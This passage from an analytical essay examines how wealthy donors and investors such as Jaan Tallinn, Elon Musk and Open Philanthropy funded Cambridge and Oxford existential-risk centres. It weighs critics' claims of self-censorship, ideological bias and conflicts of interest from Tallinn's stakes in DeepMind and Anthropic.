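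They list Musk's $10 million for FLI, a later $25 million programme with support from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy to FHI. They also note that Tallinn co-founded CSER and that Musk sat on its advisory board. They say the list isn't complete, and it leaves out TWCF and the Leverhulme Trust, which gave the Cambridge centres far more than the published gifts from Tallinn and Musk. William Lever, whose fortune founded the Leverhulme Trust, was rich but had no plans for artificial intelligence.

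The usual reply is that without rich donors there would have been no field to criticise. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names Tallinn and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, as key funders in the early years. Public funders turned down the Cambridge founders, which supports this reply, although the refusals were narrow enough that another attempt might have succeeded. Needing the donors would be a good reason to take their money, but it wouldn't show that the money had no effect on the research.

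Cremer and Kemp's claim about dangers and remedies bears most directly on research. They complain that the field prefers speculative risks such as AI to better-understood ones such as climate change, because it is easier to tell a story in which AI kills everyone. A field that works like this, they warn, "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather study how several disasters might combine with a society's weaknesses. CSER was already doing some of this under its second TWCF grant, which began two years before their paper appeared and paid for work on how global risks interact.

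"Democratising Risk" argues that the field's best-known books recommend building dangerous technologies in a safer order and seldom consider stopping them. As a counterexample, it cites a 1976 treaty that banned the hostile use of weather modification and seems to have curtailed further research. An investor in technology might well prefer a field that doesn't discuss bans, but at least two of these donors later supported something close to one. In March 2023 FLI, which Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, and Musk signed it. The letter is weak evidence of what university researchers felt free to recommend in 2021, though, because FLI is a campaigning organisation and published it more than a year after the paper came out.

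### How the paper was received

When the paper came out, Cremer published an account of how hard it had been to write. The paper was in its 28th version, and more than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish, and over whether funders in the effective altruism movement would stop supporting them and their institutions.

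Some reviewers, often senior scholars, told Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp privately that people who criticized effective altruism's central figures could lose their funding, and mentioned Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, some of those who insisted that no techno-utopian approach existed went on to try to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders who believed in it. Others thanked the pair in private but asked not to be named.

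This is the best available evidence of self-censorship near these institutes. Cremer and Kemp had something to lose by publishing their account, and its detail makes it more convincing. But it is one side's account, and the scholars and their workplaces are unnamed, so it can't show that anyone at CSER or FHI tried to stop the paper. Some reviewers may have just thought the paper was bad. The account also contains no evidence that a donor threatened anyone, and Cremer said that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears were justified. But even an unjustified fear can lead people to censor themselves.

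William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, replied that he was sorry and would be glad to fund serious criticism of its ideas. The offer was generous but slightly awkward, because critics who accepted would be taking money from the people they were criticising.

CSER kept Kemp. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) still listed him there fifteen months later. In 2024 an anthology reprinted the critique, close to a chapter by Rees, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. So an early-career researcher could criticise the field's main ideas and its donors without losing his place at Cambridge. This does not show that nobody there held back, because people who stayed silent would not have tested the centre's tolerance. And the funder that worried the reviewers was Open Philanthropy, which CSER depended on much less than FHI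 did.

### Claims about the wider movement

Other critics address the culture of AI safety as a whole. Shazeda Ahmed discussed her research on this culture in a talk at Princeton's centre for information technology policy and published it with several colleagues in 2024. They describe an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Four activities hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

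Ahmed and her colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a discussion group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. A donor may have paid for every stage, though nobody has told the student what to think. They point to the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund gave money to many such projects in 2022, before the exchange went bankrupt later that year. They think the community remained healthy after the collapse.

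This helps to explain how a field can come to agree with its donors. But Ahmed and her colleagues were describing a community, and didn't set out to test whether a particular grant changed a particular conclusion. Their description also fits some of the institutes better than others. FHI supplied some of the community's basic reading and supported the blog that drew Tallinn in, and CSER's managers appealed for help on the community's forums. CFI, however, recruited philosophers, psychologists and literary scholars, many of whom had probably never visited those forums.

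The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that the wish to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, comes largely from these ideologies, which have their roots in the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America. They argue that racist and other discriminatory attitudes therefore survive among the people who build such machines, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid blame. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, includes Tallinn and Musk among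 the funders.

People often inherit an idea without the motives of those who first had it, so claims about the attitudes of those who hold it today need their own evidence. For FHI, critics can point to Bostrom's 1996 email, though Oxford accepted that his apology was sincere. The argument hardly works for CFI, whose research on the whiteness of imagined machines Gebru and Torres would presumably welcome. Leverhulme, which had no stake in AI, paid for a centre whose agenda widened in this direction. If the donors shaped CFI, they did so mainly by not interfering in its research.

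Torres, one of the field's harshest critics, was still able to publish alongside people at the institutes. The anthology that reprinted Cremer and Kemp opens its first part with a history of existential risk studies by Torres and SJ Beard, a Cambridge researcher.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue containing Ahmed's paper, discuss computer science in general, not just AI safety. According to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), they think the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Even if they are right, the criticism applies less to centres whose members publish mostly in journals of philosophy, risk analysis or literature.

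Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises nearly the opposite worry, that researchers concerned about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual world outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. Campos and Schiff describe part of that world, including forums for sharing research without formal peer review, and repeat the complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". A university institute provides some protection against this, because outsiders such as those on FHI's appointment panels don't have to share its assumptions. So the donors may have had their largest effect through their choice of institution. Most of the money that Tallinn now gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund goes to groups that don't have to meet a university faculty's standards.

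A common complaint is that talk of future catastrophe serves AI companies by making their products sound powerful and distracting people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this complaint into the causal claims that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, and lets companies turn attention to the future. Each claim depends on whether the effect happens and whether the talk causes it. Companies in many industries ask to regulate themselves, for instance, so AI companies would probably do so even if no one had heard of existential risk.

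The study of AI's dangers and the financing of AI were connected in at least one case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had persuaded Tallinn, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor, according to Campos and Schiff, though the company might have found the money elsewhere without Yudkowsky.

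### Tallinn's investments in AI companies

Tallinn funded research on AI's future and also invested in AI companies. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which started in 2010, and one of its directors, and CFI's own profile of him mentions both roles. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so he probably still had his stake when he was paying to set up CSER. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, had helped to judge FLI's competition in 2015.

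Accounts differ on whether Tallinn's worry about AI or his investment in DeepMind came first. Fortune (2020) reported that his experience as an investor in DeepMind "first ignited" his concerns about superhuman AI. Tallinn himself has traced them to Yudkowsky's essays, which he read before DeepMind existed. The dates make his account more plausible. It also affects how one judges him, because it means he invested in a company whose goal he already considered dangerous.

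Tallinn told Semafor that he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, only some of them AI companies, and that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". A company sells a limited number of shares at a time, so any that a worried investor buys can't go to an indifferent one. The worried investor may also get a seat on the board, or at least a hearing.

The argument depends on the number of shares being limited. For example, a company might want $100 million and have offers for all of it. If Tallinn buys $20 million of the shares, other investors buy $20 million less, and the company has the same amount to spend. But if the company sells $120 million of shares to make room for him, it has $20 million more for building AI, and he would have sped up the thing he feared. In practice a popular start-up may do some of both, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of each.

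Open Philanthropy faced the same objection after it granted $30 million to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. According to Campos and Schiff, critics said the money had helped OpenAI succeed and so had accelerated AI. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money from somebody else, perhaps slightly earlier, and that the grant had given Open Philanthropy some say in OpenAI's approach to safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody knows.

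Tallinn himself had given a reason to doubt this kind of company. In 2018 he said that he supported almost only non-profits, because an organisation that pursues both the good of the world and profit won't be the best at either. He added that AI companies typically promise to do fundamental research and then turn it into a commercial advantage, which almost never works. Three years later he led the investment in one. He may have decided that such companies would succeed after all, in which case it mattered more who owned them. That would fit his wish to displace careless money, but the two goals would still conflict.

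By the spring of 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other AI companies he had funded had not signed FLI's letter calling for a pause. He saw a contradiction between their leaders' private concern and their public efforts to avoid acting on it. His verdict is perhaps the best evidence against his own argument, because he had more reason than any other investor to think the companies were listening to him.

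Critics also suspect a financial motive. An investor in AI gains if the technology grows, and might prefer researchers who want to make it safe over those who want to stop it. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field neglects bans is easier to believe when a donor owns shares in companies that a ban would hurt. An investor's name can also make a company look responsible. Tallinn's reputation had already made the argument about AI risk more respectable, and it may have done the same for Anthropic.

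Tallinn has an answer to the charge of greed. In 2018 he said, half joking, that he thought the human economy would quite likely not survive human-level AI, so there was no point in accumulating money that would soon be meaningless. He has given away large sums since. He also supported a pause that could have reduced the value of his own shares, and an investor who only wanted profits would be unlikely to pay people to warn that the companies he had invested in might destroy the world. He may still have had a stake in how the research turned out. Successful investments would leave him with more to give, so everyone he supported had a reason to want them to do well.

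If Tallinn's investments had biased the work at Cambridge, CSER or CFI might have been lenient towards DeepMind or Anthropic, or avoided the question of whether companies should build such AI systems at all. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, by comparing what the centres' researchers wrote about those two companies with what they wrote about others and with what researchers elsewhere wrote. Tallinn provided only a small share of the two centres' income, which makes a strong effect unlikely, especially at CFI, but he had unusual access to CSER as one of its founders.

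The same question now arises on a larger scale. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and a stock market listing would turn much of that wealth into cash. Commentators on the effective altruism movement's forum have asked what will happen if an AI company's staff become the main funders of the groups that are meant to watch it. Tallinn made his first fortune from Skype, so his early gifts didn't depend on AI, whereas money from Anthropic's staff would depend on it almost entirely. That money may become available just as CFI has to replace its Leverhulme grant.
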